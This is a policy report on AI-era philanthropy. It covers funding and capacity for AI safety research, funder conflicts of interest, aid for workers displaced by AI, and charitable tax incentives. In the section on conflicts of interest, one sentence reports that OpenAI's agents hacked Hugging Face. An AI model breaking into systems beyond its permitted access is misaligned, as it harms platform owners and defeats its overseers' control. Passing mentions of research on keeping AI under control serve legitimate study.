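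Information has less effect in ordinary fundraising. For *The effect of effectiveness* (2017), Dean Karlan and Daniel Wood added scientific evidence of impact to some of the letters that an anti-hunger charity mailed to past supporters. On average the evidence made no difference. Past donors of larger sums became more likely to give and gave more, while past donors of small sums became less likely to give. Evidence may therefore appeal to bigger donors, although even the bigger donors on a mailing list are much less wealthy than billionaires.

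Caviola and Joshua Greene, a psychologist at Harvard, tried a method that lets donors keep giving to a favorite cause. *Boosting the impact of charitable giving with donation bundling and micromatching* (2023) reports online experiments in which some participants had to choose between their favorite charity and one that experts rated highly effective. Others could also split the money between the two. The option to split raised donations to the effective charities by 76%. Offering to match donations, at a rate that rose with the share going to the effective charity, raised donations to those charities by a further 55%.

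Suppose 100 people each have $100 to give, and 30 of them choose the effective charity when they must pick one, so it receives $3,000. If letting people split their gifts raised that by 76%, the charity would receive about $5,300. The total would still be $10,000, so splitting would displace about $2,300 from people's favorite charities.

The researchers then built a public website, Giving Multiplier, on the same principle. Donors choose a favorite charity and an effective one and decide how to divide their gift between them, and other donors fund the matching money. The site raised more than $1.5 million in its first 14 months. The average pledge by an Anthropic founder, about $16 billion, is more than 10,000 times that amount.

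Nobody seems to have tested advice on billionaires with a randomized experiment, and there are too few of them for a good one. Small donors have little reason to spend a day investigating a $100 gift, so a simple prompt can easily sway them. A founder with billions can hire a research staff, so a prompt matters less and careful analysis matters more. Matching is also harder, since few people could match a billion-dollar gift. Letting donors split their giving between causes probably carries over best to very large gifts. A founder can thank a university with a small part of the fortune, and may be willing to hear advice about the rest from an adviser who accepts that choice.

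### Whether AI donors will choose differently

Age is one reason to expect AI donors to give differently. The median donor on the Chronicle's list was 73.5 years old and only two were under 40, while most of Anthropic's founders are decades younger. AI donors also tend to believe that their own industry poses urgent risks. Olson expects them to favor ambitious bets and measurable results over having hospital wings named after them.

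Another reason is effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and argument to find where money does the most good. *From Carnegie to Claude* (The New Indian Express, 2026) reports that many of Anthropic's founders and staff have close ties to it. Dario Amodei wrote about his own donations on GiveWell's blog in 2010, long before he was rich. The ties may be looser than they look, since Daniela Amodei, his sister and co-founder, told *Wired* in 2025 that she did not identify with the term.

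People have predicted a new kind of donor before. In the 2000s, technology founders promised to bring business methods to charity. Phil Buchanan of the Center for Effective Philanthropy recalls in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Tracking a Quarter Century of Giving* (2025) that their approach later fell out of favor. Mark Zuckerberg's $100 million gift to the public schools of Newark, New Jersey, became the standard warning. Twelve technology donors gave $10 billion in 2025, and $6.8 billion of that was Bill Gates's gift to his foundation and Paul Allen's bequest to start another. In *Bill Gates was a top 3 philanthropist last year* (Campbell, Schmitz and McDougle, 2026), the public policy scholar Lindsey McDougle notes that younger wealthy donors often state different priorities, but considers it an open question whether those preferences will reshape giving.

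AI donors also differ in outlook. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, and his husband wrote in their Giving Pledge letter that they would support "technology that helps create abundance," The Chronicle of Philanthropy reported. The OpenAI foundation's first large commitment, of $25 billion, covered health and curing diseases as well as protection against AI risks. Anthropic's $50 million for Bay Area nonprofits followed the older pattern of giving close to home. AI donors will probably fund safety research and global health far more than earlier donors did, while still giving a good deal to medicine and local charities.

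### The dispute over effective altruism

The movement's influence worries some people who agree with its aims, because a few advisers with similar views could direct enormous sums. The circle is small enough that Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and led the organization that became Coefficient Giving, now works at Anthropic and is married to Daniela Amodei. When many donors follow the same analysis, they also share its mistakes. In 2024 GiveWell concluded that it had been underestimating the value of GiveDirectly's cash program by a factor of three to four, which meant that donors who relied on the older figure had all undervalued cash too.

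One reply is that large gifts are already concentrated. Campbell and colleagues point out that Michael Bloomberg alone gave 19% of the top donors' 2025 total, and that ten donors gave nearly three quarters. Advisers at least publish their reasoning, which is how outsiders know about GiveWell's error, whereas a donor who funds a stadium doesn't have to explain why. The reply is weaker on shared mistakes, because donors with different tastes do not all make the same mistake.

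The Trump White House has attacked the movement more broadly. Olson reports that it has emphasized the movement's interest in animal welfare and its comparisons of the value of different lives. Taylor Budowich, a former White House official, circulated a line from Amodei's 2010 post, which judged an adult's death "perhaps 2 or 3 times worse" than an infant's. Budowich called such views "insane beliefs."

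Defenders can answer that anyone with a limited budget makes these comparisons, including a health ministry choosing which vaccine to buy, and that most people make them without writing them down. The money has not followed Amodei's ranking either. GiveWell's main recommendations, such as malaria prevention and vitamin A supplements, mostly save children under five. GiveWell also helped pay for a survey of low-income people in Ghana and Kenya, who tended to value saving young children more than saving adults, and used the answers in its estimates.

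Some of the disagreement is about values, so better evidence won't settle it. Showing that a grant cheaply improved the welfare of chickens won't persuade people who don't care about chickens, and some critics object to private donors setting public priorities at all. The dispute is also a risk for safety research, because if voters come to see the field as one movement's project, a tax credit for it could disappear when the government changes. Safety groups that also have funders from outside the movement would be less exposed. A foundation board worried about relying on one movement could hire two advisers who disagree and let each direct part of its grants, though it would have to pay both.

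## How much AI safety research could use

Coefficient Giving, the largest funder of AI safety work, committed $168 million to technical safety research, security and building up the field in 2024. It committed $351 million in 2025 and expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. In August 2026, it committed $352 million. The common claim that safety research is underfunded dates from years when the field received far less, so it needs to be rechecked.

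A field can be too small for the problem it works on and still be unable to spend more money well this year. Extra money helps only if research groups can hire and supervise people and study the AI systems that matter. Policy designers therefore need to know how much money the field receives now, how much more it could use, and when.

### What outside funders give

The *AI safety funder bulletin* (2026), a digest for people seeking grants, covers eleven funders outside the AI companies. The table uses the bulletin's figures, except in the row for Coefficient Giving, which uses that organization's own.

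| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | What the figures include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $351 million | Over $1 billion | Technical safety, security and building up the field |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Gifts it directs for donors to reduce AI risk |
| OpenAI foundation | None | $250 million | Apparently all its AI resilience grants, including biosecurity |
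| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | Preventing misuse, the welfare of AI systems, cooperation between them |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Mostly extinction risk from AI, including efforts to restrict it |
| Six smaller funders | $29 million | $50 million | Mixed; two have no estimate for 2026 |
| Total | About $500 million | About $1.8 billion | |

Several of these figures are rough. Longview's 2026 figure is double the amount it directed in the first half of the year, and some money is counted twice because funders give to one another. Funders also commit money before it is spent. Redwood Research, which studies how to keep AI systems under control even if they try to evade it, is due to receive more than $70 million from Coefficient over two years, so counting the whole sum in 2026 would overstate that year's spending.

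The definition of AI safety changes the total even more. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (PierreChuzeville, 2026) put spending on "strict" AI safety at $220 million for 2025, less than half the table's total and less than Coefficient's figure. This narrower number is closer to spending on safety research in the sense used here. Coefficient's recent grants include $160 million for Resolution, a new organization doing alignment research (work on making AI systems reliably pursue the goals people intend), which plainly counts as safety research. They also include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which publishes data on AI progress and its economic effects. Safety researchers use that data, but collecting it is not research on controlling AI.

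Governments contribute less. The UK AI Security Institute has had about £66 million a year, part of which pays for testing companies' models, and the US equivalent started with up to $10 million for 2024. The UK institute also runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million grant fund that combines public money with contributions from companies and philanthropies.

### The OpenAI foundation's resilience grants

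The OpenAI foundation's row needs the most correction. The foundation held about $167 billion in assets at the end of 2025 and gave about $41 million that year to more than 200 organizations, according to a tax filing quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's Nonprofit Becomes Largest US Charity, With $167 Billion* (2026). Comparing those two figures is a little unfair, since the foundation started the year with only about $14 million on hand. In March 2026 the foundation's chair, Bret Taylor, announced in *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* that it expected to invest at least $1 billion over the following year across all its programs.

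One of those programs is AI resilience. Wojciech Zaremba, the OpenAI co-founder who runs it, wrote in *Resilience in the age of AI* that the foundation was finalizing more than $130 million in grants. The program covers biosecurity, cybersecurity, AI's effects on young people and the safety of AI models. Only the model safety work is clearly safety research in the sense used here. The OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Model Safety* describes that work as testing models independently, attacking them to find weaknesses, and researching how to interpret, align and control them.

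There seems to be no public breakdown of the $130 million among the four areas. Equal shares would put about $33 million into model safety. The bulletin's $250 million estimate for 2026, which relies on the same announcement, would then fall to about $60 million, and the table's total to about $1.6 billion. Even these figures may be too high. In August the foundation was still looking for the model safety program's first grantmaker, and in early November none of the ten latest announcements on the OpenAI Foundation's website was about model safety grants. Its health work is further along. *Public Data for Health* (Mahajan and Trefethen, 2026) reports more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets.

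### What the companies spend

There seems to be no published figure for what the leading AI companies spend on safety research. The nearest thing is OpenAI's promise in July 2023 to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to a team working on how to control AI systems smarter than people. The company disbanded the team within a year, and Fortune reported that the team never received the promised share.

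A figure for a company's safety spending would be hard to interpret. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and a better product, so the company could count the cost as safety or product spending.

OpenAI spent $6.7 billion on research and development in the first half of 2025, according to The Information. That is about 13 times what all the funders in the table gave in the whole year, though some of OpenAI's money paid for safety work. The outside field is small by comparison, but the gap does not show how much more money the field could use, because training a frontier model costs far more than most safety experiments.

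### What limits how fast the field can grow

The most obvious limit is a shortage of trained people. Coefficient reports "more promising projects than there are people to work on them," and it now spends some of its money on increasing the supply. Twelve days after first speaking with the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, it approved $10 million to help him start an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Unless new people enter the field, higher salaries mostly move the same researchers from one employer to another.

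Acceptance rates for training programs and grant proposals would help measure the shortage, but funders rarely publish either. The rates would also be hard to interpret, since a funder may reject a proposal because money is short or because the proposal is weak. Macroscopic does not reply to most of the proposals it receives, because it finds most grants through its own research. Coefficient expects to keep turning down good proposals so that it can concentrate on its biggest bets.

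New people also need supervisors. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026), Luke Muehlhauser, who leads an AI grantmaking team at Coefficient, described the same problem among grantmakers. His team can hire people straight from university, but only so many before it needs more experienced managers.

Money solves the shortage of computing power more directly. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research AI alignment* acknowledges that independent researchers often struggle to do work that needs frontier models and a lot of computing power. Coefficient now encourages grantees to ask for larger computing budgets. The OpenAI Foundation's *Program Officer, AI Resources* describes the foundation's aim to go further by giving grantees AI systems to do part of the work. If that works, a grant could pay for more research without a matching increase in researchers, though people would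 still have to choose the questions and check the answers. The foundation is hiring staff to find out how much AI work its grantees can use and where the returns start to fall.

Outside researchers can pay to use a company's public models, but money cannot get them access to its unreleased models or the internal workings of its systems unless the company agrees. OpenAI, for example, chooses who joins its Safety Fellowship, which, according to Campus Technology's *OpenAI Launches Safety Fellowship to Fund External AI Research* (2026), offers outsiders six months of stipends, model access and technical support.

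Grantmakers are scarce too. The bulletin estimates that about 30 of Coefficient's grant staff work on AI safety, so $1 billion a year comes to roughly $33 million each. Muehlhauser expects a new grantmaker to direct more than $30 million in the first year, and possibly more than $100 million. At those rates, granting another $5 billion a year would take 50 to about 170 more grantmakers. Coefficient extended a hiring deadline in May 2026 because too few people had applied.

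### What ten times the money would buy

Suppose the outside field employs 440 researchers at $500,000 each a year, including computing and support staff. That costs $220 million, the narrow estimate for 2025. Suppose donors then promise ten times as much, $2.2 billion a year for five years. Because newcomers need supervisors, assume the number of researchers can grow by half each year.

| | Now | Year one | Year five |
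|---|---|---|---|
| Money offered | $220 million | $2.2 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Researchers | 440 | 660 | About 3,340 |
| Spending at $500,000 each | $220 million | $330 million | $1.7 billion |
| Spending at $1 million each | – | $660 million | $3.3 billion |

With ten times the money, the number of researchers would grow by only half in the first year, but by the fifth year it would be more than seven times the original number. By then, donors would have offered $11 billion in total, and the field would have spent about $4.4 billion. If funders doubled the budget per researcher, mostly to pay for computing, total spending would reach about $8.7 billion, including money saved from the early years.

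The result depends heavily on the growth rate, which is a guess. If the field could double each year, it would have enough researchers to use the full $2.2 billion in the fourth year. If it grew by 20% a year, it would have only about 1,100 researchers after five years.

PierreChuzeville's more detailed model gives a similar picture. In its base case, money available for strictly defined safety work rises from $0.41 billion in 2027 to $6.84 billion in 2028, as the wealth of Anthropic's founders and the OpenAI foundation becomes easier to spend. The field could use only $0.92 billion that year. About $20 billion would accumulate unspent by the end of 2032, and the field would catch up in 2033. These are scenarios, not forecasts, and they depend on assumptions about how much of the wealth goes to safety. The $0.92 billion limit looks low, since Coefficient alone expects to commit more than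 that in 2026, although it defines safety work more broadly and some of its grants last several years.

### Whether money is still the main constraint

Muehlhauser writes that dozens of philanthropists hope to put tens of billions of dollars into AI safety and governance within a few years, but most of that money is waiting for a very small number of advisers who can find and check projects. If Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. On this view, a tax credit that attracted more donors would mainly add to the money waiting.

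He was writing to recruit grantmakers, so he had a reason to stress the shortage. One commenter, who has evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund, replied that five organizations could each use another $10 million at once. That fund's temporary hires direct millions of dollars after a month or two of investigation. The commenter reasoned that if this works, Coefficient could do the same.

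Muehlhauser answered that good organizations can have funding gaps for several reasons. Coefficient may lack the staff to review them again soon, or may think another grant would do less good than its other options. Some organizations also want money from other funders, which is scarcer. The five gaps add up to $50 million, about 5% of what Coefficient expects to commit in 2026. Some groups could therefore use more money now, but these gaps do not show that the field could use billions.

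Capacity also depends on the funding that organizations expect to receive. Coefficient says it is expanding partly because organizations need time to hire and plan, so money now is worth more to them than money in two years. A five-year commitment lets a research group hire supervisors before the students arrive. A tax credit that lasted only for 2028 would instead draw in money when PierreChuzeville's model shows the largest surplus. The evidence supports steady growth in funding much better than a sudden tenfold increase.

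### Who pays the critics

Money from outside the AI industry is harder to find. Coefficient's largest source is the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, who invested early in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn, who funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, led Anthropic's first large funding round. Together with the OpenAI foundation, these funders account for about 70% of the table's expected total for 2026. The donors behind most of the field's money therefore face the same conflict of interest as a founder who holds company stock and funds safety research.

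Research budgets can also rise and fall with the value of AI companies. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, writes that outside scrutiny of these companies is increasingly "a derivative of frontier AI valuations." A crash in AI shares could therefore cut the budgets of researchers who might explain what went wrong.

The conflict of interest can also favor harsh findings. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, Redwood's chief scientist helped investigate. Redwood's main funder gets most of its money from Moskovitz and Tuna, whose stake was in Anthropic, OpenAI's rival. Such a funder could gain from harsh findings about OpenAI and lose from harsh findings about Anthropic. Nothing suggests that this influenced the investigation. Some funders also act against their own financial interests. Tallinn's priorities include speed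 limits, liability laws and off-switches for AI, which could reduce the value of AI companies.

The OpenAI foundation has a more direct conflict of interest. Nine of its 11 directors also sit on the company's board, according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, a report by critics of the company. The foundation also plans to negotiate with OpenAI for the models and computing power it will give grantees, so a researcher who found a serious fault could depend on the company for both money and access.

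*Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero, 1998) examined 106 reviews. Of those by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 94% concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 13% of the others. Donors are likely to bias AI safety research less than this, because tobacco companies wanted a particular answer, while many AI safety donors are themselves worried about AI.

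Drug research is a closer parallel. Andreas Lundh and colleagues (2017), in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices were about a third more likely to reach favorable conclusions, even though the studies' methods looked no weaker on standard checks. Sponsors can still influence results, for example by comparing their drug with a weak alternative. Outside reviewers who check only the methods would miss this, so independent people also need a say in which questions get funded.

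Grant terms can protect research results from funder influence. OpenAI gave $2 million in November 2026 to a research network on AI and children whose teams control their conclusions and publish negative findings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI pledges $2 million for research on AI and child safety* (2026). A funder can still decline to renew a grant with such terms.

A blind trust addresses the donor's financial interest by having an independent trustee manage the assets without telling the donor what the trust holds. It works poorly for a founder who puts in shares of one company, because the founder knows the trust holds them until the trustee sells. Selling the shares and buying a broad mix of investments works better, and it also protects research budgets from a fall in one stock.

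Pooled funds make it harder for any one donor to punish a grantee. FAR.AI, a safety research nonprofit, secured more than $30 million from several funders in 2025, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026). But those funders included Coefficient and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, so a fall in Anthropic's value could hurt two of them at once. The AI Safety Fund is a pool of more than $10 million from AI companies and philanthropies. The Meridian Institute, an outside organization, administered it until the institute began closing in 2025, according to *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* by the Frontier Model Forum, the AI companies' own association.

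The Health Effects Institute, which funds research on air pollution, is a sturdier model. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry have jointly funded it since 1980, with an independent board and scientific committees in charge of the research. When industry groups disputed two large studies linking fine particles in the air to earlier deaths, the institute commissioned a reanalysis of the data. The reanalysis, published in 2000, largely confirmed the original findings.

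## What displaced workers need and how much charity can cover

Safety research may struggle to use all the money donors offer it over the next few years. Aid for people who lose their jobs to AI is easier to spend money on, because a charity can send cash to a household within days, but with enough job losses the cost would exceed any private fortune. How much donors could cover depends on how many workers need help, how much each one needs, and what the government already pays.

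### How many jobs AI has cost

Economists at Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 through October 2026, or about 5,000 a month. US employers lay off or dismiss around 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so by this count AI accounts for about 0.3% of the total. In November 2026, nearly seven million people were unemployed, a rate of 4.0%, which is low by historical standards.

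The count includes only cuts that a company announced and blamed on AI, so it misses hiring freezes and teams that shrink as people leave (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Goldman crunches the layoff math*). Goldman's model put the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in the affected industries as of June, more than twice the average pace of the announced layoffs.

The count may also include layoffs that AI did not cause, because a company with weak sales has a reason to tell investors it is modernizing. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that tracks layoff announcements, recorded 38,579 job cuts blamed on AI in May 2026 and 1,265 in October. Changes in what AI can do don't explain a drop that large, so much of it probably reflects a few large announcements and how employers chose to explain them. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, has suggested another possibility, that companies cut jobs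 to free up money for AI, whether or not AI can do the work.

The harm is easier to see among particular groups. *Employment Data Now Showing Signs of AI Taking Human Jobs* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Goldman found weaker employment in marketing, graphic design, customer service and some technology jobs, and that a bank memo in October said the effects had reached finance, telecoms and administrative services. A Stanford study described in *Goldman Sachs Counts 208,000 AI-Linked Layoffs Since 2023* (Faisal, 2026) found that employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations was about 19% lower than it would otherwise have been. Many of these young people were never hired in the first place, rather than laid off.

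*Goldman says AI layoffs are starting to leave a 'long-lasting' scar* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that workers aged 35 and over are hurt most, need about five weeks longer to find a job, and often end up in another job exposed to AI. The best-known study of earlier layoffs, by Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan in 1993, followed long-serving workers in Pennsylvania who lost their jobs in mass layoffs. Years later they were still earning about 25% less than they would have otherwise, or $15,000 a year less for someone on $60,000.

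Forecasts of AI job losses vary too much to plan around. The Boston Consulting Group estimated in April that AI could eliminate as many as 25 million US jobs over five years, according to ABC News' *AI is plowing through the workplace* (2026). That month, OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) argued that the early evidence showed no simple pattern of job loss, though OpenAI has a commercial interest in that conclusion because it sells the technology.

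### What the government already pays

Unemployment insurance, which states run under federal rules, is the main support for people who lose a job. It costs roughly $35 billion to $40 billion a year when unemployment is low. A typical recipient gets around $470 a week for about 15 weeks, or about $7,000 in all. Fewer than a third of unemployed people receive it, partly because benefits usually end after 26 weeks and partly because people without a recent work history, such as graduates looking for a first job, don't qualify. Some states are also much less generous than others. Florida has long capped benefits at $275 a week and limited them to as few as 12 weeks.

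Job training gets far less. The main federal training law gave states about $2.9 billion in fiscal 2024, including about $1.1 billion for laid-off workers. The United States spends "hundreds of billions of dollars a year" on higher education, training and unemployment insurance together, according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Gina Raimondo and Eric Holcomb Launch RAISE US* (2026), but most of that goes to colleges, which mainly serve people at the start of their careers.

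Congress has also let its most generous program lapse. Trade Adjustment Assistance gave workers who lost jobs to foreign trade up to 130 weeks of income support while they retrained. In July 2022 the Labor Department stopped certifying new groups of workers. Reviving the program would do little for people who lose jobs to AI, because it covered only layoffs that officials attributed to trade.

An AI version would need a similar finding, which would be harder to make. Imports leave customs records, but if a company cuts 500 customer service jobs, an official would have to decide whether the cause was a chatbot, weak sales or the cost of a new data center. The employer's explanation is poor evidence. A program open to anyone who loses a job would avoid this problem, but it would also have to cover many people whose layoffs had nothing to do with AI.

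### The charitable money on offer

The largest private effort is RAISE US, a nonprofit that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, a Democrat, and former Indiana Governor Eric Holcomb, a Republican, launched in June 2026. It started with more than $500 million from backers that include Anthropic, the OpenAI foundation, Amazon and Microsoft, and aims for $1 billion. By late October, new commitments from Apple, AT&T, the Bezos family, Google and Walmart had brought the total to over $735 million, according to *RAISE US, new group to help steer AI-era workforce* (Allen, 2026). The commitments run over several years, and the group doesn't disclose how much each backer committed.

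RAISE US works through state governments because states control community colleges, professional credentials and many business incentives. In Arkansas it is backing an AI tool that helps people choose careers. In Maryland it will expand a program that offers recent high school graduates a paid year of service in fields short of workers, such as health care. About 15 staff and consultants will oversee the pilots, according to Human Resources Director's *Tech giants back $500M push to retrain American workers* (2026), so each would be responsible for roughly $49 million committed so far. The group will need many more people, or large partners, to spend the money well.

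The OpenAI foundation has committed an initial $250 million. In *Economic Futures in the Age of AI*, Siddarth and Zaremba divide the work into measuring AI's effects on the economy, helping workers through the transition, and designing new ways to share the gains. Help for workers could include support during a job search, easier access to unemployment insurance and wage insurance. The foundation hasn't published how it will allocate the money across the three areas. An equal split would provide about $83 million to help workers worldwide.

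Anthropic's $200 million is for research. *A research agenda for the Economic Futures Research Fund* (2026) invites proposals mostly between $5 million and $30 million, so the fund would pay for about seven to 40 projects. Possible projects include guaranteed jobs for the long-term unemployed, changes to unemployment insurance, and a "fire drill" in which a state would rapidly expand a few programs to see how well they work during a surge of job seekers. A further $150 million will pay for fellowships that place early-career people in communities across the country. Anthropic's separate Public Benefit Fund could also make direct payments to people, but the company has announced no plans to pay displaced workers.

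RAISE US, the OpenAI program and Anthropic's research fund add up to about $1.2 billion. The true sum may be lower because Anthropic and the OpenAI foundation also support RAISE US, so some dollars could be counted twice.

### The cost of helping each worker

Suppose each displaced worker receives $10,000 of training and $15,000 of income support, or $1,250 a month for a year. That $25,000 package isn't lavish, because it is less than the $60,000 worker in the earlier example loses in earnings over two years.

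| Workers who lose jobs in a year | Training only ($10,000 each) | Training and income support ($25,000 each) |
|---|---|---|
| 59,000 (the average pace of Goldman's count) | $0.6 billion | $1.5 billion |
| 100,000 | $1 billion | $2.5 billion |
| 1 million | $10 billion | $25 billion |
| 5 million (Boston Consulting Group's upper estimate, spread evenly) | $50 billion | $125 billion |

If RAISE US and the two AI programs spent all of their $1.2 billion on this package, they could help about 47,000 people once. That is fewer than the layoffs Goldman counts in an average year, and most of the money is meant for pilots and research.

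The AI fortunes could do more. The middle estimate for the Anthropic founders' pledge, $8.4 billion a year, would pay to help about 336,000 workers a year if the founders supported nothing else. Even the highest estimate, $22.4 billion a year, would not cover one million workers. Helping five million a year would cost more than Americans gave to all human services charities in 2025. Donors could afford to help the workers that companies now say they have replaced with AI, but not everyone who would lose a job in a wave as large as Boston Consulting Group considers possible.

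### Which kinds of training raise earnings

The better programs use sectoral training, which prepares people for jobs in one industry where local employers are hiring. Staff screen applicants, teach skills that employers in the field recognize, help with problems such as child care, and help graduates find work. *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (Lawrence Katz and colleagues, 2022) reviewed randomized trials of this approach and found that participants' earnings rose by 12% to 34% after training. Nine years after enrolling in Project QUEST, which trains people in San Antonio for health care jobs, participants were still earning over $5,000 a year more than the control group.

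Training costs vary widely. In the early 2010s, providers in WorkAdvance, a large trial, spent between $5,200 and $6,700 per person. Year Up, which gives young adults six months of training and a six-month internship, spent about $28,000 per person, and employers covered more than half of that. The program raised participants' earnings by about 53%, or $1,900 a quarter, soon after they finished.

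These results may not apply to people who lose jobs to AI. The trials mostly enrolled low-wage workers, and WorkAdvance providers accepted only about one in five applicants. Katz and colleagues concluded that much of the gain came from moving people into better-paid industries. A marketing analyst who loses an $80,000 job already worked in a better-paid industry, and a certificate in computer support could lead to another job that AI threatens.

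Large programs can also work less well than small trials suggest, because trainees compete for a limited number of jobs. If a town has 200 openings for medical technicians, training 100 people can work well, but training 1,000 would leave at least 800 without one of those jobs. Bruno Crépon and colleagues tested for this effect in France by varying the share of young job seekers who received intensive placement help in each of 235 areas. They reported in 2013 that the gains came partly at the expense of job seekers who got no help, particularly where the labor market was weak. A state-wide fire drill of the kind Anthropic proposes could measure this effect in the United States.

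General retraining has a weaker record. In a study for the Labor Department, the policy research firm Mathematica randomly assigned job seekers in 28 areas to three groups. The first could use basic services such as job listings, the second could also get personal help from staff, and the third could get all of this plus funding for training. Over 30 months, access to personal help raised earnings by 7% to 20%, depending on the data source, but access to training funds added nothing measurable. Thirty months may be too short for a fair test, since people earn little while they study, but the result suggests that donors should fund career advisers before general courses.

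The evidence on Trade Adjustment Assistance conflicts. Mathematica matched participants with similar workers outside the program and found that participants were earning less four years after losing their jobs. Some government investigators approved more applications than others, so approval was partly a matter of luck. Benjamin Hyman used this variation in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) to estimate that approval raised a worker's total earnings by about $50,000 over ten years. Hyman's method is more convincing because it doesn't depend on finding similar enough workers outside the program. His estimate covers the whole package of benefits, so the income support may have contributed as much as the training.

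### Wage insurance and cash

Wage insurance replaces part of the pay that workers lose when they take a new job at a lower salary. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, workers aged 50 or over could receive half of their lost pay, up to $10,000 over two years. Someone whose salary fell from $48,000 to $36,000 would get $500 a month and reach the $10,000 limit after 20 months.

*Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024), by Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive, compares workers just above the program's age limit with those just below it. Workers eligible for wage insurance were 8 to 17 percentage points more likely to have a job during the first two years, and earned about $18,000 more over four years. They estimated that the program paid for itself through lower unemployment benefits and higher tax receipts. Covering a million workers at $10,000 each would cost at most $10 billion before those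 savings.

A randomized trial in Canada in the 1990s was less encouraging. The government offered displaced workers 75% of the gap between their old and new pay for up to two years if they found a full-time job within 26 weeks. The offer raised full-time employment by only about four percentage points and had little effect on unemployment benefits. The American evidence is more recent and covers older workers, who usually face larger pay cuts, so both results may be accurate for the workers studied.

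Cash payments reliably relieve hardship, but they don't seem to speed the return to work. OpenResearch, a nonprofit that Sam Altman helped fund, randomly chose 1,000 people with low or moderate incomes in Texas and Illinois to receive $1,000 a month for three years, while 2,000 others got $50 a month. Those who got $1,000 worked one to two hours a week less than the others and earned roughly $1,500 to $2,000 less a year, but the payments left them about $10,000 a year better off. Few of them had just lost a job. Displaced workers may use the money to hold out for a better position, or may need it for rent.

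### Where charity fits and where it can't

Donors can pay for trials that governments seldom run. The OpenResearch payments cost about $40 million, which the AI donors could afford. Paying 1,000 people a livable $2,500 a month for three years would cost $90 million, almost half of Anthropic's research fund. But if a trial helped states use their unemployment insurance money 1% better, the gain would be at least $350 million a year.

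Donors can also reach people whom public programs leave out, such as graduates who can't find a first job or workers whose benefits have run out. Giving $5,000 to each of 100,000 such people would cost $500 million. Finding them is the hard part, because a charity can't see state benefit records unless the state shares them. RAISE US already works with governors, so it could negotiate that access.

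Private money can also start sooner. Raimondo expects little bold action from Congress in the next few years and has said, "I don't think we can wait a few years." Governments can move quickly in a crisis, though. US unemployment programs paid out about $900 billion during and after the pandemic, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, estimated that $100 billion to $135 billion of that went to fraud. A charity that builds and tests better ways to verify claims before the next surge could save more public money than it could give to workers itself.

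Only a public budget can promise help to everyone who qualifies. Unemployment insurance spending rises automatically as more people lose jobs, while a charity has a fixed sum and must turn people away once that money is spent. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* sets out plans for unemployment of around 5%, around 10% and higher, and concludes that voluntary action "isn't a substitute for a government response." In its worst-case scenario, a large share of the workforce would need lasting income support, which would require new taxes.

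Critics also object to who sets the priorities. DeVaan, who studies the donations of the very rich, told Fortune (2026) that AI companies can't define their own altruistic mandate and that the public must do it. RAISE US has a partial safeguard because philanthropies, not companies, pay for its policy lab. Anthropic's fund is in a more awkward position because it invites research on which taxes should pay for support for displaced workers, including taxes on companies like Anthropic.

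How much AI donors could give also depends on why workers lose their jobs. If AI replaces many workers and the companies' profits soar, the donors' fortunes would grow along with the need. If the AI boom collapses instead, their shares would fall just as data center construction stopped. Goldman estimates that data center work has lifted construction employment about 319,000 jobs above its normal trend, more than all the layoffs Goldman has linked to AI.

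## Using tax deductions to change how much is given

The United States already encourages charitable giving by letting taxpayers subtract their gifts from their taxable income if they itemize, which means listing their deductible expenses instead of taking a flat standard deduction. The deduction costs the Treasury tens of billions of dollars a year, and it treats gifts for AI safety research or laid-off workers like any other charitable gift. Changing it would draw more gifts from people with AI fortunes only if the change affected what giving costs them and they cared about that cost.

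### What a donated share costs its owner

The tax price of giving is what it costs the donor, after tax, for a charity to receive one more dollar. A donor who gives $1 in cash and deducts it at 35% saves 35 cents in tax, so the tax price is 65 cents.

Shares that have risen in value cost less to give because the donor also avoids tax on the gain. Founders' basis (the amount they paid for their shares) is usually close to zero, so nearly all of the value is gain. If a Californian in the top tax brackets sells $1 of these shares, 23.8 cents goes to the federal government and 13.3 cents to the state, which leaves about $0.63. A charity can sell the same shares and keep practically the whole dollar. The donor therefore gives up about $0.63 per dollar donated, which is the tax price without a usable deduction. A full 35% deduction lowers it to about $0.28. These figures leave out California's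 own deduction, which can take off up to 13 cents more.

They also assume that the owner would otherwise have sold the shares. Many rich owners keep their shares and borrow against them when they need cash. If they hold the shares until they die, their heirs owe no income tax on the gain up to that point, although the estate may owe a 40% tax on its value above an exemption of $15 million per person. An owner who plans to sell in several years falls between these two cases. Bakija and Heim's *How Does Charitable Giving Respond to Incentives and Income* counts the tax on such a future sale at 70% of its full amount, because a tax bill costs less the later it comes.

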